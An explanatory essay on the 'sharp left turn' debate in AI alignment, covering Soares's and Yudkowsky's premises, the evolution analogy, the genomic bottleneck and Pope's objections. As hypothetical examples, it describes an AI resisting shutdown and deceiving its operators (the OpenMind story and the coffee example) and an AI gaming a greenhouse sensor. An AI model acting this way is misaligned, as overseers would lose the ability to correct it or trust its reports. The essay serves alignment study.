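# Defenses of the sharp left turn analogy when AI weights are trained directly

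## Genomes, gradient descent and the sharp left turn

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in AI development in which a system's capabilities begin to generalize far beyond the situations it was trained on, but its alignment does not. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its designers want it to pursue, so after the transition, a system would be very capable but would no longer pursue what they intended.

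Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, coined the term "sharp left turn" in June 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he expected some team eventually to build a system that could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expected safety properties that had seemed solid until then to fail at that point. His reasons involve skills that many tasks share and goals that training determines only loosely, but his central comparison comes from biology.

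Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, counting its effect on relatives who carry the same genes. For example, a childless woman who keeps her sister's children alive through a famine increases her own inclusive fitness. Over many generations, selection gave our ancestors hunger, a liking for sweet food and a desire for sex. In their environment, people with those appetites tended to leave surviving children, without needing to know what a gene was. Soares points out that later learning about genes did not change what people wanted: they use contraception, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation of reproductive benefit.

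How much this tells anyone about AI depends on how closely the process that shaped human brains resembles the process that shapes neural networks.

### How selection shapes a brain

Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce individuals with slightly different genomes. Some leave more offspring than others, and their genetic variants become more common. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm that runs over generations, with the number of an individual's offspring as its signal.

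Two processes, development and learning, lie between an animal's genes and its behavior. During development, cells divide and neurons follow chemical cues toward their targets, so an animal is born with much of its wiring in place. Learning then changes the synapses, the connections between neurons, for as long as the animal lives. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop and learning as an inner loop nested within it. An animal's offspring inherit half of its genome but none of the changes that learning made to its synapses.

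Biologists and psychologists disagree about how much of behavior comes from the outer loop of evolution and how much from the inner loop of learning within a lifetime. Zador leans toward the innate side, pointing to colts that walk within hours of birth and to young deer mice that dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents even when raised by foster mothers of another species. He grants that humans, who mature slowly, are an outlier, and that inborn circuits often supply only a scaffold for learning. For example, the brain area that handles faces seems to be inborn, but people learn to recognize particular faces.

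### How gradient descent shapes a network

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers of today's large models first expose the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. They then refine it with further examples and with rewards for desirable outputs, and the weights keep changing throughout.

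Gradient descent is the usual method for deciding how to change them. The computer runs the network on some examples and measures the error. It then works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight alone moved slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − α · ∂U/∂xᵢ

In this rule, xᵢ is one weight, U is the measured error (the "loss"), ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The arrow means the value on the right replaces the one on the left.

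A network with a single weight shows how gradient descent works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight x, the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and the error is the squared difference between the output and the right answer. With x = 1, the output is 2 and the error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to x is −4, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to 1.4. The output becomes 2.8 and the error drops to 0.04. Training a large language model repeats this step many times, adjusting billions or trillions of weights at once.

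Mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, but this difference from gradient descent is less important than it seems. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a procedure that never calculates a slope. It changes all the weights of a network by small random amounts and keeps the new weights if the error has not risen. If the error has risen by ΔU, it keeps them only with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. They proved that as the changes become very small, the weights move on average exactly as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of a change. A single run follows the same course with random noise added.

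This finding covers one network with a fixed layout, not living things, and the paper says that more complicated evolutionary schemes, such as those that also mutate the layout, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. But it helps locate the difference between natural selection and gradient descent. Random mutation and gradient descent can lead to much the same result when both act on the weights, but natural selection does not act on the weights of a brain.

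Writers disagree about which biological process gradient descent should be compared to. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a short exchange on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) proposed that natural selection searches over a brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, chosen by engineers. Its counterpart would then be whatever changes synapses during a lifetime. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this was basically correct, but added that another school, in which he placed the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives lifetime learning a smaller role. Zador had instead thought that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training a network from random weights, because such a network has to acquire everything an animal inherits as well as everything it learns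 from experience.

### The genomic bottleneck

The genomic bottleneck limits how directly selection can shape the brain's wiring. Zador uses the term for the compression into the genome of whatever inborn abilities evolution has captured. This compression is unavoidable for a large brain because a genome holds far less information than the brain it builds.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a ceiling of about one gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, or at least 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 460 terabytes, even without recording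 the strength of each connection. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

A genome can have enough room to specify all the wiring of a small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a full table of which neuron connects to which would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome could hold about 200 million bits.

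Both human figures are rough. Much of the genome has nothing in particular to do with the brain, so 750 megabytes is an upper bound, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, has since argued from an estimate of 7.5 megabytes. *Constructive connectomics*, a paper on how growing nerve fibres find their way, objects that a full table of connections overstates the information a real brain needs, because it allows for far too many wirings that no brain would ever have. The objection is fair, but it doesn't change the main point. A genome can build a brain only because brains are regular enough for short rules to describe, and selection can alter only those rules.

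Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Others match neurons by the molecules on their surfaces, or repeat one small circuit many times. Zador suspects that having to encode the wiring in the genome favours generic rules that work for hearing as well as for sight. He also notes that genomes can grow much larger than ours (one lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA), which suggests to him that the tight limit on the size of ours may be beneficial.

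Shuvaev and colleagues tested part of this idea with artificial networks. They used a small network with about 2,000 parameters to generate the roughly 600,000 weights of a network that reads handwritten digits. The digit network could then read 94 percent of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained one. A compact set of wiring rules can evidently carry a good deal of skill. It is less clear whether the rules are also more general. The digit rules did not help a network learn to recognize pictures of clothing, but rules from a larger image network did help with photographs of house numbers when the researchers reused only its early layers.

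A more recent paper, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), compares direct and indirect training in networks built out of repeated modules. The networks learned memory tasks, such as reporting whether the last few digits of a binary sequence add up to an odd or an even number. In one version, gradient descent adjusted the connections between modules directly. In the other, it adjusted only a small "genome" network, which produced those connections. Both versions learned equally difficult tasks. As modules were added, the number of adjustable parameters grew under direct training but stayed nearly constant under indirect training. The connections produced by the "genome" were much alike from module to module, while the directly trained ones were not.

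So researchers can put a bottleneck into gradient descent, just as they can apply random mutation directly to weights. Neither experiment is evidence about goals, since these networks only classified pictures or kept track of digits. But together with the result of Whitelam and colleagues, they show that how a process searches is separate from what it can change.

Ordinary AI training adjusts a model's weights directly, with no genome in between. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about 2,000 times the storage of the human genome, though the model has only about one thirty-sixth as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. The file's contents matter more than its size. A genome is a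 set of instructions for growing something that will then learn, whereas the file holds the finished weights, so a copy of it has everything the original learned.

### Proxies, distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

The debate over the comparison relies on three terms from machine learning.

A proxy is something that went along with the intended goal during training and that the system may come to pursue instead. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) give the example of schools in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Test scores are a reasonable guide to what pupils know until the scores become the target and teachers start teaching to the test. Scores can then rise without any gain in knowledge. School authorities chose this proxy, but a learner can also pick up one that nobody chose, as humans did with sweetness, which used to be a good sign of nourishing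 food.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. Someone who learned to drive on dry roads in a warm country faces a distribution shift when they rent a car in Norway in winter.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI that behaved correctly in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met friends at restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what she prefers" led to the same bookings. When the pandemic arrives, she asks for video calls, but the assistant keeps trying to get her to a restaurant and even talks her out of her worries about infection. The assistant is still good at arranging meetings and could arrange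 the video call. Shah and colleagues make that ability part of their definition, so an assistant that broke down and booked nothing would not count.

In their account, the feedback in such a case was underspecified, meaning that more than one goal fitted everything the system had met in training, though the feedback need not have been wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives two possible causes. Training may lack variety, or a proxy may match the intended goal during training and diverge from it afterwards.

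Humans, who eat sweets and use contraceptives, fit this description well enough if reproduction counts as the intended goal. But natural selection could shape them only through the genome, which holds 750 megabytes of building instructions, and could never directly change a motive in someone's brain. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the behavior. This raises the question of how much of the comparison holds if AI training has no such bottleneck.

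## The 2022 argument: shared skills, loosely fixed goals

The sharp left turn argument comes from two posts of June 2022. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, published a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Soares's post followed the same month and, as Byrnes noted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), elaborates on something in that list. Neither man wrote out a formal argument, and Yudkowsky called his own list poorly organized, but their reasons amount to six premises:

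1. A powerful AI will have to act in situations far from those in its training, because developers cannot safely or cheaply rehearse the ones that matter most.
2. Training a system on an exact measure of success does not make that measure the system's goal.
3. Mistakes in belief and reasoning cause errors, which training corrects. A goal that matches the intended one on every training case causes no errors, so training leaves it alone.
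4. A fairly simple set of reasoning skills works for many tasks, so varied training pushes a system toward it. Nothing comparable pushes the system toward the goal its designers had in mind.
5. Those skills give a system reasons to get around the limits its designers trained into it, whatever its goal happens to be.
6. The skills can grow quickly, and partly outside training, so many safety properties may fail at about the same time.

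Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that once capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than alignment.

### Why training corrects beliefs more than goals

Suppose developers train an AI to run a greenhouse. They want healthy plants, and they score the AI with a sensor that measures how green the leaves are. If the AI overestimates how much water tomatoes need, the roots rot, the score drops and gradient descent changes the weights responsible. As Yudkowsky puts it, "reality hits back" at a wrong belief. The same is true of a bad method of forming beliefs, because it keeps producing wrong predictions.

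Suppose the AI's goal is a high sensor reading rather than healthy plants. As long as the sensor works, both goals lead to the same watering and the same score. Gradient descent changes weights in response to errors, and this difference in goals produces no errors.

False beliefs can escape correction in the same way. If every greenhouse in training were in the Netherlands, the AI might believe that June days are long everywhere, and no error would reveal the mistake. But the two cases differ after training. When someone installs the AI in Australia, its plants do badly in June, which gives it a reason to revise its belief about daylight whether its goal is healthy plants or high sensor readings. If its goal is high readings, though, and it finds that it can get them by pointing the sensor at a green wall, it has made no mistake by its own standard and has no reason to revise that goal.

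The developers could notice the green wall and train the AI not to do that again. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that training can suppress bad behavior that people have seen. He worries about systems so powerful that the first serious failure would leave no chance to correct it. Developers cannot let such a system try to kill people and then train it not to, and they cannot risk a million failed attempts at a task such as building molecular machinery. They would therefore have to train on safe, low-stakes cases and rely on the result to hold elsewhere. He adds that human raters make systematic errors and that a capable system can fool them, so even the corrections people do make may train the wrong behavior.

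So the argument depends heavily on how much harm a first failure does. For a greenhouse, a few rounds of mistakes and retraining would probably be good enough.

### The attractor well and its free parameter

Yudkowsky's simplest example of a skill that generalizes is driving. Nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones. He thinks intelligence as a whole is similar, with a relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated thinking machines work at all and why brains that never evolved for space travel could get people to the Moon. This shared core of capability is a set of reasoning skills that serves many different tasks and goals.

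Soares describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", meaning a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares compares the logic behind those lessons to arithmetic, where a few simple laws cover every case of people pooling their apples and dividing them up. He thinks this also explains how natural selection could produce general intelligence without foresight.

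The well has a "free parameter", a quantity that the rest of the structure leaves open, which here is the AI's goal. In a navigation app, the free parameter is the destination. A better map and better route-finding help the app get a driver anywhere faster, but they don't determine where the driver should go. Soares sees no similar well that would pull an AI's goal toward the one its designers prefer.

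One possible objection is that some goals are easy to find. An AI does not need a subtle grasp of ethics to work out that its operators don't want it to kill everyone, and "defer to the operators" seems a fairly simple idea. In a July 2022 follow-up, Soares accepted that some goals are simpler to represent than others, but argued that this does not show how to make an AI pursue one of them. His example is an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal that involves no ethics and can be defined precisely in chemical terms. Even if developers trained a system to make diamond-like things in many environments, he would expect it to pursue something else once its capabilities increased sharply.

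The claim that alignment has no simple core is the least supported part of the argument. Both men assert it in their posts without proving it. Whether trained networks have a shared core of capability is also an empirical question.

The last step in the argument is that skill at reaching goals works against whatever limits the designers have added. An AI with this skill can work out that it will not reach its goals if someone switches it off. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that fetches coffee, which cannot deliver the coffee if it has been switched off. He compares training such a system to accept shutdown with training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. Enough training might produce the wrong answer on familiar questions, but everything else the system has learned about addition pushes toward 444, so he expects the exception to fail on new problems.

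### OpenMind's apparent success

Soares combines these points in a story about a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains its AIs in many video games and simulated worlds, and has good luck getting them to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. It trains them to let characters marked as operators remove them from a game, so that they will be easy to shut down, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that their side effects will be small. It also gives them moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and they learn to answer these as well as any other kind of question. The team concludes from these results that alignment was easy.

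Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that training continues to work. But the shutdown training fails, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown, deceiving its operators when that helps.

The two kinds of training looked equally successful beforehand, but the premises explain why Soares expects their results to diverge as the system becomes more capable. Wishful thinking leads to bad plans in every environment, including ones the system has never seen, so growing skill reinforces the training against it. But several motives would lead the system to let an operator end the game in the games it trained on, including deference to operators and a habit of yielding to characters with a certain mark. As the system gets better at planning, it also gets better at noticing that shutdown would stop it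 from achieving its other aims.

OpenMind is a thought experiment, so it shows what the premises imply but gives no evidence that they are true. It also omits much that a real team might do, such as testing whether the systems recognize operators who lack the usual mark.

Soares explains in a footnote why an AI's good answers to moral questions do not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues and learn from them more easily than squirrels do. But if someone made both species intelligent enough to understand inclusive genetic fitness and eat purely for the sake of reproduction, this advantage would not make the chimpanzees any more likely than the squirrels to get rid of their hunger. Similarly, an AI can become very good at working out which answer people consider right without being motivated by it. Answering moral questions is a skill, and training corrects wrong answers to them as it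 corrects wrong answers about chemistry.

This leaves little that could count against the theory in advance. Soares expected AIs to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn, and he expected those improvements to create a false sense of security. He admitted that people who doubt his view may go on doubting it until it is too late. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. But he did not say what those thresholds were, only that he hoped to recognize them. His distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it is sound, but because his theory predicts good behavior until the moment of failure, that behavior does not support the theory either.

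### What evolution contributes

Evolution comes up in most of the argument, but usually after Yudkowsky or Soares has given a reason that does not depend on it.

| Premise | Source | Mentions evolution? | Mentions a genome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI must act far from its training | Yudkowsky | No | No |
| 2. Training on a measure does not make it the goal | Yudkowsky, Soares | Yes, as evidence | No |
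| 3. Training corrects beliefs more than goals | Yudkowsky | Yes, as an illustration | No |
| 4. Skills have a shared core and goals do not | Yudkowsky, Soares | Yes, mainly as an illustration | No |
| 5. General skills work against trained limits | Yudkowsky, Soares | Only in a footnote by Soares | No |
| 6. Skills can grow fast and outside training | Yudkowsky, Soares | Yes, as evidence | Yes, in contrast to culture |

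The passage on reality hitting back is typical. Yudkowsky first explains why errors lead a system to correct its beliefs but not some of its goals. He then says that this is the abstract story of how our ancestors' abilities eventually grew enough to reach the Moon while their motives drifted away from inclusive genetic fitness. He expects the same dynamic under natural selection and gradient descent. The reasoning supports him at least on the narrow point that if two goals produce identical behavior throughout training, the training signal cannot favor one over the other, whether the process adjusts a small genome or trillions of weights. The kind of process could still affect which of the two goals the system ends up with.

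Others have also made the case without evolution. Ronny Fernandez, in Twitter remarks that appear in the comments on Soares's post, disliked the comparison except as an illustration and doubted that it had convinced the people who use it. He argued instead that ideal agency has a short description, so many approximations of it exist and a search can easily find one. Human values and a willingness to accept correction have no short description, so they are a small target. He based this on his own practice at finding short descriptions, which is weak evidence. A later reviewer, in *Sharp Left Turn*, was surprised by how many people in the field had read Soares's post and missed the part about specific dynamics.

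Still, evolution sometimes serves as evidence as well as illustration. When Yudkowsky says that training on an exact measure does not install that measure as a goal, he points out that this happened in the only known case, human evolution. He also says there are deep theoretical reasons to expect it again, but he clearly means the human case to persuade too.

He relies on the human case even more when he predicts that many safety properties will fail together. By his account, people abandoned inclusive genetic fitness late in their 50,000-year rise, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. They had not yet abandoned it when they took up farming, some 40,000 years in.

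Yudkowsky predicts that some readers will explain the human case away, for example by saying that gradient descent "has less of an information bottleneck", an objection that later became central. He replies that such readers give great weight to cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, and very little to the human case, the only one in which an outer process did.

That is a reasonable complaint about ignoring evidence, but it does not show that the bottleneck was unimportant. Humans are a single case, in which the outer process worked through a small genome and had no designer watching for trouble, so nobody can tell which of those features mattered. Soares himself grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training.

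The genome first appears in the July follow-up, where Soares answers an objection Vivek Hebbar raised in conversation, which Soares says he may be summarizing poorly. Hebbar argued that each step of gradient descent teaches an AI a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve. With a perfect measure of success, developers could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares replied that this assumes all of the system's cognitive gains come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, just as a huge share of modern human ability is in culture and textbooks rather than in genomes.

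The premise still concerns where new abilities build up, not the genome's small size. But the argument now depends on biology, because natural selection had no quick way to act on what people learned from books. If an AI gains most of its skill through gradient descent, the process that makes it more capable also continues to act on its goals, and Soares's reply is much weaker. The reply is stronger for an AI that makes discoveries after training and uses them to make more.

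### Scientific skill without coherent goals

An early commenter on Soares's post questioned the comparison between AI development and human evolution. The commenter argued that the two will be alike in some ways and different in others, and that any solution to alignment will use at least one of the differences. We therefore can't judge from the human example whether a proposal uses a difference well. The commenter also asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing an intelligence, which would give Soares more than one example to learn from.

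Soares comes close to an answer in the follow-up, where he imagines a critic objecting that natural selection never tried to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness, so a little cleverness in training might be enough. He responds that the problem arises robustly and by default, and that every clever idea he has considered looks likely to fail. He then asks the critic for specific ideas. This moves the discussion to particular proposals, as the first commenter had wanted, but Soares doesn't say which differences between AI and evolution matter.

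The commenter also asked about the shared core of capability, supposing that there is one logical structure to thinking accurately, which helps with science, and another to pursuing goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. The commenter asked why an AI wouldn't come close to mastering the first well before the second. The commenter had the impression that Yudkowsky considers them basically the same structure, and asked what intuitions or theorems supported that.

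Even if two abilities share a deep structure, one could still arrive long before the other. Matter and energy, for example, are fundamentally the same thing, and someone living before the industrial revolution might have concluded that people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon be making vast amounts of matter. They would have been wrong, because by Einstein's formula E = mc², creating a single gram of matter takes about 25 million kilowatt-hours.

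Yudkowsky's coffee example suggests why skill at science and reasons to resist correction might arrive together. A long research project requires someone to keep working toward a result when an instrument breaks or a method fails, and the planning that gets around a broken instrument could also get around an operator. But much scientific work consists of shorter steps, with people choosing the aims and checking the results. The comment shows that a common structure does not settle the timing, though it does not show that skill at science will come first. The timing matters because if that skill came much earlier, people could use very capable systems for a while before those systems had strong reasons to resist correction.

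### Learning a world model and a reward function separately

The second commenter argued that evolution is an imperfect comparison because it directly selects a policy, a complete rule for how to behave in any situation. The commenter is probably Vanessa Kosoy, because the comment outlines the writer's own research programme, which uses a framework called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published work under that name in late 2021, according to AXRP's episode *14* (2022), a podcast interview with Kosoy.

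She contrasted this with "model-based" AI, in which a world model predicts what will happen, a reward function scores each outcome, and a planner uses both to choose what to do. She thought that separating these parts inherently makes alignment generalize better, though not nearly enough to solve the problem.

The separation helps when, for example, a bridge closes on a delivery robot's route. The robot updates its map, and its goal of getting parcels to the right people stays the same. A robot that had only learned successful habits might have learned to head for the bridge for its own sake.

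Kosoy expected each part to fail in its own way. The planner is the safest, because the AI can use its world model to try out a plan in any imagined scenario, limited only by computing power. The reward function is the hardest to get right, because what people want is complicated and the examples they give may contain systematic errors. The reward function is Soares's free parameter again, but confined to one part of the system, where designers can at least work on it directly. She proposed that the AI learn its user's preferences only from the user's behavior before the AI existed, so that it could not make its task easier by changing the user.

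She partly agreed with Yudkowsky that reality exposes false beliefs in a world model. But she later added that a model might be wrong in only a few special places and still do great damage there. This weakens the contrast between beliefs and goals, because some false beliefs may cause no trouble until the first time they matter.

Another commenter objected that natural selection specified brains that learn, not people's individual decisions. Kosoy replied that by "policy" she meant all behavior, including the learning algorithm. Selection acts on genotypes according to how well their carriers reproduce, with no separate test of how accurate the carriers' picture of the world is.

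With that clarification, her point holds, but it is about how designers divide up an AI and what they grade. Being trained by gradient descent or lacking a genome does not by itself give an AI such an advantage. A large language model usually has no separate reward function that its designers can inspect while it runs. Its knowledge and any goals it has picked up are in the same weights, even though gradient descent can adjust every one of them.

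## The 2023 objection: training sets every weight

Yudkowsky had predicted that some readers would explain away the human case by pointing to differences between natural selection and gradient descent. In the spring of 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, did so at length. He argued that human evolution provides roughly no evidence about how hard it is to align an AI, because natural selection shaped the machinery that learns human values, whereas gradient descent shapes the mind that results from learning. Part of his argument came from an essay Byrnes had written two years earlier, before the sharp left turn had a name.

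### The genome as source code

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, asked how people would come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could learn to do almost any intellectual work. He broke the comparison with evolution into three claims. An outer process, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner algorithm. The outer process does the real design work, so the engineers can't explain how the result thinks. And the inner algorithm is the whole AGI, able to work out new things without further help from the outer process, just as a person can answer a hard question without first raising several generations of descendants. Byrnes expected AGI to fit two of these claims at most, and he preferred a different set of counterparts:

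| In humans | In an AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write to train and run the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Evolution has no row in this table because engineers do its job.

Most of his reasons were about engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they designed their aeroplanes themselves instead of evolving them. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thought this was because automated search is good at finding programs that are extremely complicated but need little compute, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, but running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. Engineers who copied evolution would have to run each candidate, perhaps for more than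 a year, before making a small change and starting again. Byrnes thought they would lose patience and go back to ordinary debugging.

This was a forecast about how people would build AGI. He had no idea which route would make safe AGI easier, and he expected serious problems with the system's goals on either one. He also thought the comparison with evolution might hold if gradient descent produced a system that already knew a great deal and could keep extending its knowledge while its weights stayed fixed. He considered this unlikely and saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a partial example at most. Later language models come closer, since they work through long, unfamiliar problems with fixed weights. The table may therefore be right about the genome but omit something important, a second learner inside the trained network.

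### Two training runs

Pope's first essay of 2023, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, was a reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. In it, he divided every learning system into three levels. The top level is the instructions for how to learn, which are the genome in humans and the training code in AIs. The middle level stores the results of learning, in the pattern of connections between neurons in humans and in the weights in AIs. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies those results to the present situation.

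Knowledge, habits and values belong mostly to the middle level. Gradient descent changes this level at every step, but natural selection has little direct influence on it.

Pope concluded that the usual story about evolution mistakes two training runs for one. Ancestral and modern humans are similar learners that received different data, and nobody alive today learned anything on the savanna. In the usual story, evolution trained humans on the savanna and then released them into a world of supermarkets, where they behaved in ways the training had not prepared them for. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than a single system does when it moves from one setting to another, so anyone who treats the two runs as one will expect trained AIs to be less predictable than they are.

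Yudkowsky's example in the interview was ice cream. He said humans evolved to want honey and cooked gazelle, and then ice cream turned out to suit their taste buds better than anything in the ancestral environment. In Pope's account, ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favoured brain circuits that reward eating such food. When a modern child eats ice cream, those circuits fire and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out. The preference comes from a reward during the child's own training, so Pope advised developers, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He didn't claim this was easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose details nobody knows.

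How well the idea of two training runs fits humans depends on how much of their motivation is learned. Pope granted that the genome directly sets up a few circuits, such as those for heartbeat and some reflexes, and that it influences values through the reward circuits. He thought people learn nearly everything else, including their values. If Zador's emphasis on inborn behavior also applies to motives, then selection did train some motives, and people brought them from the savanna into the modern world without retraining. A taste for ice cream is partly learned and partly inherited, since a child learns to like ice cream in particular but is born with the circuit that rewards sugar.

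Pope preferred to compare AI training with the way individual people acquire their values. In 2022 he estimated that this comparison should supply about 60 percent of the evidence on how a system's values relate to its training, and human evolution only about 4 percent. He soon shifted much of the weight to experiments on neural networks, and by April 2023 he claimed only that human learning was more informative than evolution, which he called a very low bar.

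### Landmines for hubcaps

The April 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, dealt mainly with the sudden growth of human abilities, which Pope explained by culture. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans pass some of theirs on. He supposed that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts a generation of selection across a whole population as equal to one update in one brain, but even large errors would probably leave a wide gap.

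On this account, human abilities took off because culture let people pass on much more of what they learned. Before that, nearly all learning took place within individual lifetimes and was then lost. AI developers waste much less, since they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting weights. They do start each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would save comparatively little. Pope therefore saw no similarly large waste in AI development that could be eliminated to produce a sudden jump in abilities.

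To repeat evolution's failure by the same mechanism, he wrote, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Build an inner learner whose own training signal makes no reference to human values.
2. Give that learner billions of times more optimizing power than the outer process that built it.
3. Let it run without any supervision or intervention from the outer process.

In the human case, the inner learner is the brain, which learns from rewards and prediction errors. Neither refers to genetic fitness. Natural selection also does nothing to correct a teenager who is picking up habits that will leave her childless.

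Pope compared a developer who met these conditions to an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because its owners, "insane space clowns", fitted armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers' cars could also catch fire, for example if a fuel tank ignited in a crash. But if those carmakers studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels to stop flying fragments, which would do nothing about the fuel tank. For the same reason, Pope did not want people to use evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration.

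Pope's car example shows what he requires of anyone defending the evolutionary comparison. They must show either that AI training meets the three conditions or that the human outcome had a cause that doesn't require them. The first replies to Pope mostly looked for such a cause.

To argue that developers would not meet the second condition, Pope cited attempts at two-level optimization, in which an outer process selects learning systems that then do most of their learning themselves. One well-known method had used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that inner learning. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubted that all of the company's work on tuning GPT-4 had used as much computing power as the final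 run. This is good evidence about training methods in 2023, but weaker evidence about systems that keep learning after their developers finish training them.

Pope allowed that progress could be rapid if AIs sped up AI research or gathered their own training data, for example by running fast cycles of biological experiments. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and he thought developers could study both in advance using existing systems.

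On AI research, he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and he expected no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. He presented no tests, though he urged others to run them. His main exception was techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, because a new design could make them useless. Others made a stronger claim in 2024, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

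Pope was more worried about AIs that gather their own data. He thought a model's values depend far more on its data than on its architecture, so a series of models trained on one another's outputs could drift away from human values. He rejected the comparison with human culture but kept part of the 2022 premise that skills can grow outside ordinary training.

### How much information gets through

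The statement that gradient descent sets every weight covers three advantages over natural selection. Gradient descent can pass more information to the system, it can correct the system's behavior more often and more precisely, and the system can have a concept of the intended goal during training. An AI could have any one of these advantages without the others, and they bear on different premises of the 2022 argument.

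Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already described this difference in information in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called the genomic bottleneck an "information funnel" and noted that deep learning has none. Evolution is limited in how fast it can add information to the genome, as well as in how much the genome can store. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general bound on how much information selection can add to a population's genomes per generation. Every bit requires some variation in how well individuals reproduce.

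If this difference matters, humans are weaker evidence that training on an exact measure does not make that measure the goal. A wish to spread one's genes would have taken up a lot of space in the genome. Hubinger and colleagues explained that early humans could not have discovered DNA with their senses, so the genome would have had to contain a model of DNA and of everything that affects reproductive success. An aversion to pain takes far less space because the senses already detect pain. People may therefore care about food and pain rather than genetic fitness mainly because the genome had little room. A network with trillions of weights has room for a much longer description of what its designers want.

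But extra capacity doesn't determine which goal a system learns when several fit the training equally well. Hubinger and colleagues thought that large capacity would make it easier to represent the intended goal accurately, but would also make training more likely to produce a system with goals of its own.

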